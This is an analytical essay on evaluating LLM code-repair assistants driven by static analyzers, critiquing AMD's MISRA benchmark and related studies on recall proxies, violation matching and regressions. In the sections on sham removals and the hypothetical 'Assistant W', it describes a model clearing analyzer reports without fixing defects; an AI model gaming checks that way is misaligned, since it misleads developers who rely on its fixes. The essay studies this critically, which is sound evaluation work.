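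A team running the local model therefore has a reasonable case for including the context. The case is weaker for the two commercial models if the goal is a lower total. Mandal and Jiang keep the context because removing it hurt the recall proxies more than it improved speed, though the effect on speed also varied by model. With context, median processing time per hunk rose from 54 to 60 seconds for Qwen, barely changed for Claude and fell from 39 to 35 seconds for GPT-4o.

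### Does the local model introduce fewer violations?

In their discussion, Mandal and Jiang concede that the commercial models reduce violations more, but credit the local model with "lower violation introduction rates". The only column in their table that reports introductions directly doesn't support this. With the full prompt, the fraction of rules introduced or increased is 0.596 for Qwen, the local model, which is clearly worse than Claude's 0.471 and barely better than GPT-4o's 0.603.

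Qwen and GPT-4o may differ by a single rule. All eighteen values in the two rule columns equal a whole number divided by 136, to three decimal places, which is very unlikely by chance. If 136 is the number of rules, the values correspond to 64 rules for Claude, 82 for GPT-4o and 81 for Qwen.

A rule apparently counts as introduced or increased if its violations rise in even a single hunk. Claude reduced violations of 122 rules and increased violations of 64, but there are only 136 rules in total, so violations of at least 50 rules must have fallen in some places and risen in others.

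The local model, Qwen, does much better when violations are counted. By the subtraction above, it added about 22 for every 100 original violations, compared with 29 for GPT-4o and 33 for Claude. Qwen also removed fewer violations, but it added only 44 for every 100 it removed, compared with 51 for GPT-4o and 53 for Claude. Qwen changed 2.88 lines per violation removed and Claude 2.29, which works out to roughly 1.4 changed lines per original violation for both, so Qwen didn't add fewer violations than Claude by editing less.

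So the paper's claim is defensible on a calculation that the paper doesn't make, though whether it holds depends on the prompt. Without the analyzer's report, Qwen, the local model, did worst, adding about 11 violations per 100, compared with 9 for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude.

Mandal and Jiang also call the lower introduction rate "precision-on-change", which is misleading. A model that deletes a safety check without breaking any rule introduces no violations, but its edit is still wrong.

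The paper's severity charts could in principle settle part of this. Unlike the table, they treat each severity level separately, so they would show whether a model had replaced minor violations with serious ones. But the chart of introductions gives each affected hunk a flat score of 1.0 and leaves out hunks that stayed clean, so it can't give a rate of harm. Mandal and Jiang cite no values from these charts to support their claim.

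Another chart compares the models in pairs, rule by rule, and reports how often each one wins. A win by one violation counts the same as a win by fifty. If a model didn't touch a rule, the comparison is neutral, so a model that avoids difficult rules doesn't lose on them. The chart is a fair way to see where each model is strong, but it can't show which model leaves the code in better condition.

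### How much the numbers could move

The table gives no uncertainty intervals for its scores. Intervals would matter here because the 314 hunks are not independent. They come from 100 pull requests in ten repositories, and hunks from the same repository share its style, build settings and typical violations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using standard errors that account for such clusters and analyzing the differences between models on the same questions. The AMD data would suit that analysis of differences well, since all three models worked on the same hunks.

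Wynter's results illustrate how clustering can widen an interval. Treating all 125 runs as independent gives Fable's 45% without the checker's findings an interval of 36% to 54%. Resampling the 25 pull requests, each of which the model attempted five times, widens it to between 28% and 62%. The AMD benchmark has four times as many pull requests, so its intervals might well be narrower, but its three net reductions lie within 1.4 percentage points of each other, which is too close to rank the models. The 11-point gap between Qwen and Claude in violations added is more likely to be real, but one repository with hundreds of copies of the same violation could account for much of it, because the scores pool all violations.

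Mandal and Jiang acknowledge several other limits:

- They have no precision metric.
- They did not test whether the edited programs still behaved correctly, so a patch could break a program and go unnoticed. They did not validate compilation separately either, although the harness rebuilds the code. If a file that no longer compiles drops out of the analysis, its violations disappear and the edit looks like a success.
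- They used no second analyzer. Coverity may report an old problem as new after an edit moves or reshapes the code, and another tool could have helped to identify such false regressions.
- The assistant can't address faults that Coverity doesn't detect, and code that depends on many files or macros may not fit in the prompt.

The missing behaviour check is the most serious of these for software written to MISRA rules, because the rules are meant to prevent runtime faults and the harness never runs the program.

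The models are also old. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives October 28, 2025, the month the paper appeared, as the retirement date for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and February 19, 2026 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o is still available to developers, but OpenAI will shut it down on January 14, 2027. Mandal and Jiang chose the commercial models partly for reproducibility, yet nobody can now repeat the Claude runs through Anthropic's own service. The scores show only how these three models performed in 2025. Newer models might remove more violations, add fewer, or find other ways to satisfy the analyzer, and we can't predict which from these scores.

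### Eight people and a high acceptance rate

Mandal and Jiang surveyed eight people inside the company for evidence from actual use. Respondents reported adopting about 50% of the suggestions immediately and about 56% after adapting some of them. They gave the comments a median of 4 out of 5 for clarity and 3.38 out of 5 for grounding, meaning how well the comments were tied to the code and the rules. They estimated an average wait of 2.75 minutes for a first comment, compared with an offline median of just under one minute per hunk.

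The survey also found that 57% of participants needed fewer rounds of human review and none needed more. One of the eight participants probably skipped the question, since 57% matches four out of seven but no whole number out of eight. A standard 95% interval for four out of seven runs from about 25% to 84%. Mandal and Jiang call the survey directional and draw no statistical conclusions from it.

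The paper's conclusion is less careful, listing "a high fix-acceptance rate" and fewer violations after merging among the system's benefits. The benchmark measured neither, since it applied every patch automatically and merged nothing into a live project. The acceptance rate can only come from the survey, in which eight people estimated their own behaviour. An acceptance rate of half may be good for a tool of this kind, but the survey had no comparison group, and its results don't show whether people rejected the other fixes because the violation was false, the fix was wrong or they were busy.

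AMD may already have better data, because its production system logs every decision to allow a deviation and the history of every comment it posts. Those records wouldn't be perfect labels, since developers sometimes dismiss good advice and accept bad advice. But a reviewer could judge both the violations and the fixes in a sample of them, which would give a first estimate of the two kinds of precision missing from the benchmark. Mandal and Jiang plan to use accepted and dismissed comments to improve the prompts and the model, rather than to estimate precision.

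## What violation counts can and cannot imply about real defects

With the full prompt, AMD's local model scored 0.493 on the weighted recall proxy, so it removed about half of the violations. That rate isn't enough to determine how many real problems the model fixed, but it does limit the possible number. Mandal and Jiang don't calculate those limits, so the numbers below are new calculations from their published scores.

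### A removal rate averages over real and false violations

Suppose that Coverity reported 1,000 violations and that 700 of them were real, meaning that something in the code needed fixing. The 70% is an assumption for illustration. A model with a removal rate of 0.493 removed 493 violations, in some unknown mix:

- At worst, it removed all 300 false violations and only 193 real ones. It then dealt with 193/700 ≈ 28% of the real violations, and 193/493 ≈ 39% of its removals hit a real one.
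- At best, all 493 were real. It then dealt with 493/700 ≈ 70% of the real violations, and every removal hit a real one.

In general, let r be the removal rate and p the share of violations that are real. Let s be the share of real violations removed, which is the recall that matters, and f the share of false violations removed. Then

r = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

Since f must lie between 0 and 1, s must lie between max(0, (r − (1 − p))/p) and min(1, r/p).

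Students of elections have used the same limits for decades. An analyst may know the racial makeup of a precinct and its vote for a candidate, but not how each group voted. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, trace the limits to a 1953 paper by Duncan and Davis and note that they require no assumptions but are generally wide. The election analyst at least knows the size of each group. An evaluator without labels doesn't know p, and the limits depend heavily on it:

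| Share of violations that are real (p) | Real violations removed, if r = 0.493 | Removals that hit real violations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 49% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 44% to 55% | 80% to 100% |
| 0.7 | 28% to 70% | 39% to 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% to 99% | 0% to 100% |
| 0.2 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 41% |

If p is at or below 1 − r, here 0.507, the model may not have removed any real violations. The sample of Android driver warnings was below that threshold, with an alert precision of 20%. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among working Python programs that language models wrote for one benchmark, 39% to 52% of those flagged by analyzers were judged safe.

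For MISRA rules, p also depends on which violations count as real. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018) point out in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* that breaking a guideline is not necessarily a software error. Rule 11.4 advises against converting between integers and pointers, but a program that controls hardware may have to convert a fixed address into a pointer to reach a device's registers. The analyzer correctly reports a violation, but the code should stay as it is. If p is the share of violations that need a repair, this one counts as a false positive.

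Researchers evaluating classifiers have run into the same problem. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity et al., 2023) computes bounds on precision and recall because they are "not identifiable" without true labels or strong extra assumptions. The AMD benchmark has no labels, and bounds can be disappointing even when most labels are present. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) calculated the best and worst possible scores for classifiers with 10% to 30% of the test labels missing, and judged the ranges too loose to be useful.

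A separate estimate of p for each rule would narrow the range. Suppose the 1,000 violations are split evenly between two rules, and that all of the violations of the first rule are real but only 40% of the violations of the second are. Overall, p is still 0.7. If the model removed 300 violations of the first rule and 193 of the second, it removed at least 300 real ones, and the range shrinks from 28–70% to 43–70%.

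Election researchers fit regressions across precincts, and the simplest version assumes that a group votes the same way in every precinct. The same regression across rules would assume that an assistant removes real violations equally often under every rule, which is hard to believe given how unevenly Sorald performed across its ten rules.

### Is the proxy an upper bound on recall?

Mandal and Jiang label their weighted proxy "upper-bound recall". Taken literally, this means that the local model's true recall was at most 49.3%, but in the best case above it was 70%. Rearranging the formula shows when the label is right:

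r − s = (1 − p)(f − s).

If every violation is real, p is 1 and the removal rate equals recall. Joos and colleagues note that earlier work on automatic repair assumed this by treating all warnings as needing a fix. If some violations are false, the removal rate is an upper bound on recall only when the model removes false violations at least as often as real ones.

False violations may well be easier to remove than real ones. A model can clear a false report of an unused field by deleting one line, while a real fault may need changes in several functions. But the opposite is plausible too. A model that interprets the hardware code correctly will leave the Rule 11.4 conversion alone and work on the violations that matter. If it removes 455 of the 700 real violations and 38 of the 300 false ones, its removal rate is again 0.493, but its recall is 65%. The label therefore fails for the model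 a team would most want, one that can distinguish real violations from false ones and leaves the false ones alone.

An assistant that suppresses false violations, such as the one Joos and colleagues built, is different. Each suppression removes a report, so f is high and the label is probably correct. A low share of real violations among the removals is then not a fault, because the assistant was right to suppress the false ones.

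New violations of a rule can cancel out removed ones in the counts, so 0.493 is also only a minimum for the share removed. Recall could therefore be higher than 0.493 even if every violation was a real defect. If the model removed 55%, the range at p = 0.7 becomes 36% to 79%.

I would call the proxy a removal rate and leave out "upper bound". Mandal and Jiang separately describe the benchmark as an upper bound on capability, but they are referring to deployment, so their description doesn't justify using the term for recall.

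### Sham removals and unreported defects

So far, removing a real violation has counted as fixing the defect. But in a sham removal, the report disappears and the defect stays. If the sensor can fail, setting `speed` to zero in the earlier sensor function is a sham removal.

Suppose that 10% of the 493 removals are shams, so that about 49 real defects remain in the code although their reports have gone. The worst case then drops from 193 real repairs to 144, and the best case from 493 to 444, so recall on the real violations lies between 21% and 63%. The 10% is also an assumption, but a reasonable one. On one benchmark, Lunghi and colleagues found that in 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases in which they steered a model with an alert, the alert disappeared but the program was still insecure, though sometimes because of an unrelated weakness.

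Shams make the "upper bound" label more likely to hold, because they lower recall without changing the removal rate. Real violations make up 70% of all violations, so without shams the label fails when more than 70% of removals are of real violations. If 10% of removals are shams, it fails only when that share exceeds 80%.

All these figures are shares of the defects that the analyzer reported. Recall over all the defects in the code is lower, because the model gets no report about the rest. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test on generated code, static analysis caught 60% of the programs that a working exploit could attack. If Coverity also reported 60% of the real defects, the 700 it found would imply a total of about 1,167, and the model would have fixed between 12% and 38% of that total. If Coverity reported only 5%, roughly what Lunghi and colleagues measured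 on their least favourable benchmark, the range would be 1% to 3%. The model may also fix a few unreported defects by accident, which would raise these figures slightly.

Setting the analyzer to report more of the doubtful cases catches more defects but tends to lower p, so changing its settings can't easily solve both problems. Bagnara and colleagues write that people who use analyzers to find bugs tend to tolerate missed defects and dislike false alarms, while people who check MISRA compliance need the reverse, because they would have to use other means to find anything the tool missed. A benchmark built largely on MISRA rules may therefore have a lower p and fewer unreported rule violations than one built on an ordinary bug finder.

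### Two assistants with identical scores

Two assistants can get identical scores and still differ greatly, as a hypothetical example shows. Each receives the same code with 100 reported violations, all of the rule against reading a variable before it has a value. Of these, 70 are real defects and 30 are false positives. Each assistant removes 50 violations and introduces 10 of another rule, which had none before. Both assistants therefore get the same results on all six of Mandal and Jiang's scores.

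| | Assistant V | Assistant W |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted recall proxy | 50% | 50% |
| Net reduction | 40% | 40% |
| Real violations properly repaired | 48 | 10 |
| Sham removals | 0 | 10 |
| False violations removed by needless edits | 2 | 30 |
| Introduced violations that are real defects | 0 | 10 |
| Working behaviour broken, with no violation reported | 0 | 5 |
| Real defects in the code afterwards | 22 | 75 |

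V traces where each variable should get its value and repairs the code there. Its ten new violations are all false positives. W sets every variable it can to zero. This is harmless in most places where the report was false, but it breaks the code in five of them and hides ten real defects elsewhere. Of the code's 70 original defects, V leaves 22, while W leaves all 70 and adds five, so a developer would be better off without W.

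V and W each made 50 edits that removed a violation. Of these, 48 of V's were correct and needed, compared with 10 of W's, which gives a fix precision of 96% for V and 20% for W. A reviewer would therefore have to read an average of five of W's edits to find one worth merging, but only about one of V's.

These numbers are deliberately extreme, and I don't know of a pair of real assistants that differ this much while scoring the same. But there is evidence that the choice of oracle changes rankings. Yu and colleagues used the same 145 tasks to rank 13 methods of choosing context for a code-writing model, once by static analysis and once by whether exploits succeeded. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If there were no ties, about 17 of the 78 pairs of methods changed places. Static analysis favoured some methods whose code merely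 contained defensive patterns. The study tested new code rather than repairs, so it doesn't measure how often repair assistants would change places.

Some researchers make a similar error in classifier evaluation when they have only positive and unlabelled examples and count every unlabelled one as negative. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet et al., 2015) shows that this can lead them to select the wrong model. An evaluator who treats a recall proxy as recall makes the opposite assumption, that every unlabelled violation is real, and runs the same risk.

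### Comparisons that survive without labels

The absolute level of recall is mostly out of reach without labels, but some comparisons are much safer. If two assistants work on the same code with the same analyzer, p is the same for both, whatever it is. The difference in their recall on real violations is then

(difference in r − (1 − p) × difference in f) / p.

Claude's weighted proxy was 0.617 and the local model's was 0.493, a gap of 12.4 points. If p, the share of violations that are real, is 0.7, Claude removed more real violations unless its removal rate on false ones was more than 41 points higher than the local model's. That seems unlikely for two models that received the same prompt and made ordinary code edits, so Claude probably did remove more real violations. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o was only 4.1 points, and a 14-point difference in their removal rates on false violations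 would be enough to reverse their order on real ones.

If a gap is greater than 1 − p, it doesn't matter how the false violations were distributed. Without the analyzer's report, the local model's proxy was 0.112, so if p is 0.7, the model removed at most 16% of the real violations. With the report, it removed at least 28%, or 21% if a tenth of the removals were shams. Unless p is below about 0.62 or many removals went uncounted because of cancellation, the report helped the model remove real violations, not only false ones.

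Other comparisons need different assumptions:

| Comparison | What must be true for the higher removal rate to mean better recall on real violations |
|---|---|
| Two prompts for one model, same code and analyzer | The prompts lead to similar kinds of edit, so that removal rates on false violations and shares of shams stay close |
| Two models, same code and analyzer | The same, but less safe if one model tends to suppress or delete and the other to repair |
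| One assistant on two codebases | p is similar in both, and so is the assistant's treatment of false violations |
| One assistant, scored with two analyzers | p is similar for both analyzers, and they report similar kinds of defect |

The last two assumptions are rarely safe. A jump from 40% to 60% between two codebases may only mean that the second has more false reports that are easy to clear. A team that only wants a shorter list from a particular analyzer, for example because a customer demands one, doesn't need any of these assumptions, because the post count directly measures the length of that list.

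A limited amount of labelling can make comparisons much stronger. Medical researchers often compare two screening tests by checking only the people who test positive, because the definitive test for the disease is invasive and costly. This can give the ratio of the two tests' sensitivities (the medical term for recall) if the disease is equally common in both groups tested, but it can't give either sensitivity on its own (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021, *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*).

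For two assistants on the same code, that condition holds automatically. A reviewer needs to judge only the violations each assistant removed and count how many were real and properly repaired. Dividing one assistant's count by the other's gives the ratio of their recalls on real violations, and the reviewer does not need to know p. The method requires matching individual violations before and after the edit.

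The comparison is not valid if the two assistants end up with different test cases. In the cervical-cancer trial that van de Ven and colleagues reanalyzed, more women dropped out of the group assigned to the more burdensome test, which may have left the two groups with different risks of disease. The same problem arises when an evaluator discards every hunk that fails to build. If one assistant breaks the build more often on difficult code, its remaining hunks are easier and contain a different set of violations. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the failed hunks and counting them as zero repairs.

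## Counting the violations a fix introduces

To count the violations that an edit introduces, an evaluator has to match each violation in the old code with the same violation in the new code, if it is still there. Unmatched violations count as removed if they are in the old code and as introduced if they are in the new code. Subtracting one total from the other isn't enough, because removals and additions cancel.

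Pairing violations from before and after an edit is difficult because the edit changes much of the information that identifies them. Adding four lines at the top of a file increases the line number of every later violation by four. Renaming a method changes the location the analyzer reports, and reformatting changes the text of the code.

### Recognising an old violation in a new place

Li and Yang (2022), in *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings*, tested what was then the standard matching algorithm. In a file that has changed, it compares an old violation with a new one in up to four ways:

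1. **Exact:** the rule, the lines and the names of the class, method and variable are all the same.
2. **Location:** the names are the same and the line has moved. The algorithm aligns the two versions of the file and tolerates a remaining difference of up to three lines.
3. **Snippet:** the names are the same and the code is identical, wherever it now stands.
4. **Hash:** the file may have a new name or location, but part of the code at the violation is the same.

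It accepts the first match it finds, which can go wrong when similar lines stand close together. In one example, three assertions break the same rule, and a commit adds four lines above them:

| Assertion | Line before | Line after |
|---|---:|---:|
| `assertEquals(a, null)` | 201 | 205 |
| `assertEquals(b, null)` | 203 | 207 |
| `assertEquals(c, null)` | 205 | 209 |

The algorithm pairs the old violation on line 205 with the new one on line 205, although they belong to different assertions. It leaves the violations on old lines 201 and 203 and new lines 207 and 209 unmatched, so it reports two removals and two introductions when nothing has changed.

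When the matching algorithm fails to pair a violation that is present both before and after a fix, it adds one false removal and one false introduction, which cancel out in the net reduction. Reporting removals and introductions separately prevents removals from hiding new violations, but makes both counts depend on the matching. The algorithm can also make the opposite error. If an assistant removes one violation and creates a similar one nearby, the algorithm may pair them and report no change.

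Li and Yang checked 3,451 of the algorithm's decisions by hand, using the histories of four Java projects. The algorithm was correct for 999 (69%) of the 1,445 violations it labeled new and 1,278 (64%) of the 2,006 it labeled removed. Renaming and other restructuring caused 437 of the errors, and shifted lines caused 366. The paper's improved matcher, StaticTracker, first accounts for any renaming it can detect, then evaluates the possible pairs together instead of accepting the first. This raised precision on new violations to 93%.

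In some of the remaining cases, it is debatable whether a violation is new. For example, the analyzer PMD reports a repeated string once, at one of its uses. When a commit adds another use, the report can move to a different method.

These figures come from ordinary commits. Matching is probably harder after an LLM rewrites a whole function, since the edit may rename, move and reformat code at once.

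Even perfect matching wouldn't show whether anyone had repaired the code. Of the 1,278 violations that were really gone, developers had fixed only 138. The remaining 1,140 disappeared for other reasons, such as deletion of the surrounding code.

### Sorald on Stack Overflow code

In *On the need to perform comprehensive evaluations of automated program repair benchmarks*, Liyanage, Licorish and colleagues (2025) counted the violations that Sorald, a template-based repair tool, removed separately from those it introduced. From 8,010 Java snippets in Stack Overflow answers, they kept the 2,393 that compiled and broke at least one of the 30 SonarQube rules whose violations Sorald can repair. These snippets contained 3,529 violations of those rules, and Sorald removed 3,423 (97.0%).

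That rate is probably too high. The researchers counted a violation as fixed if they found no violation of the same rule on the same lines of the repaired file. But Sorald's most common repair, for 1,684 violations, adds an empty private constructor at the top of a class, which pushes the rest of the class down. A violation further down that Sorald had failed to repair would then be on a different line and count as fixed. Liyanage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to extra checks, but the checks they describe apply only to new violations.

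Here, Sorald removed 44 of 46 violations of the rule about unclosed files and other resources, but it removed only 34 of 782 in the evaluation by Etemadi and colleagues. The difference gives some reason for suspicion, though it could also come from the code or from changes to Sorald.

The matching for new violations is more careful:

1. Take a violation in the repaired file and copy the code on its lines.
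2. Search the original file for exactly the same code. If it is there, treat the violation as old.
3. If not, look for a violation of the same rule on the same lines of the original file. If there is one, treat the violation as old.
4. Otherwise, count the violation as new.

This algorithm can err in both directions. Sorald often changes the formatting, so step 2 can fail on code that does exactly what it did before, and an old violation then counts as new. Joos and colleagues' evaluation of CodeCureAgent also over-counted violations on moved lines. The next example, which is invented, shows a new violation that the algorithm would miss:

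```java
// before: the variable "adjusted" is unused
private static int area(int width, int height, int scale) {
    int adjusted = width * scale;
    return width * height;
}

// after: the parameter "scale" is unused
private static int area(int width, int height, int scale) {
    return width * height;
}
```

The repair deletes the unused variable, which was the only code that read `scale`. SonarQube can now report `scale` as an unused parameter on the first line of the method. That line also appears in the original file, so step 2 classifies the violation as old.

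The algorithm counted 2,120 new violations. Two evaluators inspected 326 of them and confirmed 250, or 77%. At that rate about 1,600 of the 2,120 would be genuine, but this estimate is rough because the sample had to include every rule at least once and so over-represented rare ones. Liyanage and colleagues did not inspect the violations that the algorithm classed as old, so the number of new violations it missed is unknown.

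### Thirty rules or 673

The study's 97% figure covers the 30 rules that Sorald targets, while its 2,120 new violations come from a scan with 673 rules. The confirmed new violations involve 21 rules, only two of which are among Sorald's 30. A scan with only those 30 rules would have missed all violations of the other 19.

How bad the result looks depends on which violations count:

| What the evaluator counts | Removed | Introduced | Removed minus introduced, as a share of the original violations |
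|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Targeted violations, with additions ignored | 3,423 of 3,529 | not counted | 97% |
| The same removals, with additions under all 673 rules | 3,423 of 3,529 | 2,120 | 37% |
| Only violations that SonarQube classes as bugs | about 300 of 353 | 32 | 76% |

The bottom row adds up the study's results for each rule. The 37% is not a true net reduction, because the study doesn't report how many violations of the other 643 rules existed before the repair or how many the repair removed.

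Of the 2,120 new violations, 2,088 are code smells, many of them about indentation, comments or braces. One rule requires an opening brace at the beginning of a line, although Java programmers usually put it at the end. Some rules also conflict. Sorald gives certain classes the version number 1 to satisfy a rule that they must declare one, and another rule then flags the number as declared blindly. No project could consider all 673 rules equally important. A fairer test would count both removed and added violations using only the rules that a particular project enforces.

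Sorald's fixes introduced 32 new bugs. In one case, Sorald added an object to stop two threads from running the same code at once, but marked it `volatile` instead of `final`, which can let the threads interfere with each other. In other cases, it repaired a division that had lost its fractional part by switching the calculation to low-precision `float` numbers. This broke a rule against arithmetic on floats, one of the 30 rules Sorald targets.

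### What the failed unit tests mean

The study also tested whether the repaired code still behaved as before. The tool EvoSuite generated unit tests from the original files, and 8,212 of them passed on the original code. After the repairs 1,962 failed, which gives the reported failure rate of 24%. Apart from one failure that the researchers excluded, there were three causes:

- 1,694 tests could not use a class because Sorald had given it a private constructor.
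- 189 tests could not load a class, because 61 files no longer compiled.
- 78 tests ran but got a different result from the one they expected.

The rule requires private constructors in utility classes, which hold only shared functions, so a program normally has no reason to create objects from them. EvoSuite's tests tried to do so anyway. A private constructor can break code if another class extends the utility class, and this did stop some files from compiling. But Stack Overflow snippets come without a surrounding program, so it is unclear how often that would matter. Without these 1,694 failures, the rate is about 3%.

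Some of the 78 unexpected results may be improvements. EvoSuite treats the original code's behavior as correct, but repairing a real bug should change that behavior. For example, one rule prefers `"yes".equals(answer)` to `answer.equals("yes")` because the second form crashes when `answer` is missing, while the first returns false. A test that recorded the crash will fail after a correct repair. In 59 of the 78 failures, the test expected an error that no longer occurred. However, a major cause of the unexpected results was that Sorald deleted all the code in some files.

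The 24% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Sorald breaks working behaviour. The 61 files that stopped compiling, about 2.5% of the total, are much clearer evidence of damage.

### Three analyzers that vote

Sorald's side effects are fairly predictable because its fixes come from fixed templates, whereas an LLM can introduce almost any kind of problem. In *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for new vulnerabilities in patches for more than 20,000 issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues and the pull requests that resolved them. These patches were meant to resolve issues rather than clear violations, but the problems they introduce are counted the same way.

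The model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, received the issue and the files that the developers had changed, and it rewrote those files in full. Three analyzers scanned the code before and after the changes. The researchers counted a vulnerability only if at least two analyzers reported it in the same file. By this standard, the model introduced 185 vulnerabilities and the developers 20.

Before the vote, the two totals were almost equal:

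| | Llama 3.3 | Developers | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Semgrep | 323 | 9 | 36 |
| CodeQL | 62 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Bandit | 1,055 | 1,348 | 0.8 |
| All reports | 1,440 | 1,398 | 1.0 |
| At least two analyzers agree | 185 | 20 | 9 |

The 185 may be a count of files, since the paper labels it that way in its results table. The developers' 20 vulnerabilities were in 17 files, so comparing files with files would give a ratio of about 11.

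Voting helps because analyzers often make different mistakes. Suppose a program has 100 real vulnerabilities and 1,000 harmless places, and each of three analyzers finds 30% of the vulnerabilities and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless places, independently of the others. One analyzer would give 30 correct reports and 100 false ones, for a precision of 23%. A two-of-three vote would give about 22 correct reports and 28 false ones, for a precision of 44%. The vote nearly doubles precision but finds over a quarter fewer vulnerabilities than a single analyzer. The gain in precision is smaller if the analyzers rely on similar patterns and so make the same mistakes.

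Sajadi and colleagues accept this loss of recall in return for more reliable findings, but it can distort the comparison if it differs between the model and the developers. A vulnerability that only one of the analyzers can detect will never pass the vote. Llama's most common faults included 97 cases of command injection and 54 in which the code could execute text as a program, often through Python's `eval` function. Simple pattern rules can find many faults like these, so two analyzers are likely to agree on them. If the developers' faults were subtler, the vote would have discarded more of them. The model probably did introduce more vulnerabilities than the developers, since Semgrep and CodeQL both found more from the model, but with ratios of 36 and 1.5, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

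New vulnerabilities were rare on either side. Even 185 is fewer than one for every 100 issues.

The study also covers three agents, on about 2,300 of the issues. OpenHands introduced 195 vulnerabilities, AutoCodeRover 3 and Honeycomb 2, according to the same vote. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover used the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, so the model alone can't explain the difference between them. OpenHands had more freedom to run commands and create files, and 47 of its 195 vulnerabilities were in tests or in scripts it had written to reproduce a bug. The remaining 148 came from 15 issues, with 124 from only three, and one patch was more than 500,000 lines long.

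OpenHands therefore looks about 50 times worse than AutoCodeRover by number of vulnerabilities, and five times worse by number of affected issues. The researchers also saw OpenHands rebuild core parts of existing software. If it copied an old vulnerability into a new file, a file-by-file comparison would count the vulnerability as new.

### Checks that pass and then fail

*Does Fixing Break Security?* counts regressions by named security check rather than by line number. It tests code written for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services. The analyzer Checkov runs the checks, such as whether a storage bucket is encrypted. A regression occurs when a check passes in one version of the code and fails in the next, even if the code has moved.

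The study covers 458 tasks, two models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large) and several kinds of prompt. Each run starts with model-generated code and allows up to five rounds of repair. The 5,968 runs produced 4,440 pairs of consecutive versions that could be compared.

Using check names solves the problem of shifted lines but creates a new one, because a single check can apply to several buckets. The study therefore counts regressions in two ways. Standard mode counts a check that passed for at least one resource before and fails for at least one resource now. Strict mode requires that the check passed for every resource before and fails for every resource now. Here is what the two definitions imply for a program with two buckets:

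| Encrypted before | Encrypted after | Standard | Strict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither | regression | regression | Both buckets got worse |
| Both | One | regression | none | One bucket got worse |
| One | Neither | regression | none | One bucket got worse |
| One | The same one | regression | none | Nothing changed |

The definition makes an enormous difference to the results:

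| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs with at least one regression | 13.8% | 3.3% |
| Pairs of versions with at least one regression | 24.8% | 5.2% |

The rate per run is lower than the rate per pair because many runs contain no pair, for example because the first version passed every check. A run needs at least one pair to show a regression and can contain several, so the 4,440 pairs come from at most 4,440 runs. At least 18.5% of the runs that could regress therefore did so in standard mode.

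The paper goes too far in attributing about three quarters of the standard-mode regressions to "measurement artifacts" and defending 3.3% as its headline rate. The bottom row of the bucket table is an artefact, but the two rows above it show real losses of encryption that strict mode misses, as the paper acknowledges for partial failures. The true rate may be well above 3.3%, but the published figures don't show how often each case occurred. Neither mode counts a new resource that fails a check which had never applied to the program before. It would be better to track each check for each named resource, although the evaluator would have to match resources whenever the model renamed them. That could happen often, since in 79% of the standard-mode regressions resources were also added, removed or replaced.

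The choice of mode also affects whether one model looks worse than the other. When the prompts included retrieved security documentation, 38% of Mistral's runs and 3% of Gemini's regressed in standard mode, but neither model had any regressions in strict mode. Mistral tended to rewrite more code at a time, and the paper suggests that this produced more programs in which a check passed for some resources and failed for others.

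Of the 2,639 regressions in standard mode, 36.6% returned to passing later in the same run, usually in the next round. In strict mode, 44% did. A single regression is therefore a weak reason to stop a repair loop. But some recoveries were unstable, since in 28.5% of runs a check's result changed and then changed back.

Earlier studies of such loops usually reported the best result so far, which cannot fall. The actual average pass rate rose from 73.2% for the original code to 83.4% after four rounds, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. The paper recommends stopping after three rounds, when the rate was 83.1%. The evidence for exactly three is fairly weak, because successful runs end early, so each later average covers fewer and harder programs. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, with models that are now old.

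### Edits to code that was already correct

All these studies start from code that needs repair, but a repair assistant also meets correct code, for instance when it acts on a false positive. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measures how often a model damages correct code. The study used 20 programming-contest problems with 40 C++ submissions each, some correct and some faulty. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the hidden tests for its problem. Each problem had 23 hidden tests on average.

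The model received a program, a notice that it might or might not contain bugs, and instructions for fixing any it found. The edited program then became the input for the next round. The model saw no test results, no analyzer report and none of its earlier edits. The study defines two rates:

- The repair rate is the probability that a faulty program is correct after the next round.
- The damage rate is the probability that a correct program is faulty after the next round.

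The researchers compared edits that replace one passage with edits that rewrite the whole file. With random variation in the model's output switched off, the rates per round were:

| Model and type of edit | Repair rate, for programs that began faulty | Damage rate, for programs that began correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one passage | 2.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 10.1% | 16.5% |
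| Qwen2.5-7B, one passage | 0.4% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.9% | 9.9% |

The damage rate is higher in every row. For programs that began correct, the study also reports a 4.1% repair rate for Qwen with single-passage edits. That rate measures how often the model undid damage from its own earlier rounds, so it is the wrong figure to compare with the 42.4%.

Whether such a loop helps overall depends on how much of the code is already correct. If c is the share of correct programs, α the repair rate and β the damage rate, one round changes the share by

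(1 − c)·α − c·β,

which is positive only when c is below α / (α + β). For Gemini with whole-file edits, that threshold is 0.101 / (0.101 + 0.165) ≈ 38%. For Qwen with single-passage edits it is about 1%, so the loop would do more harm than good on almost any collection of programs.

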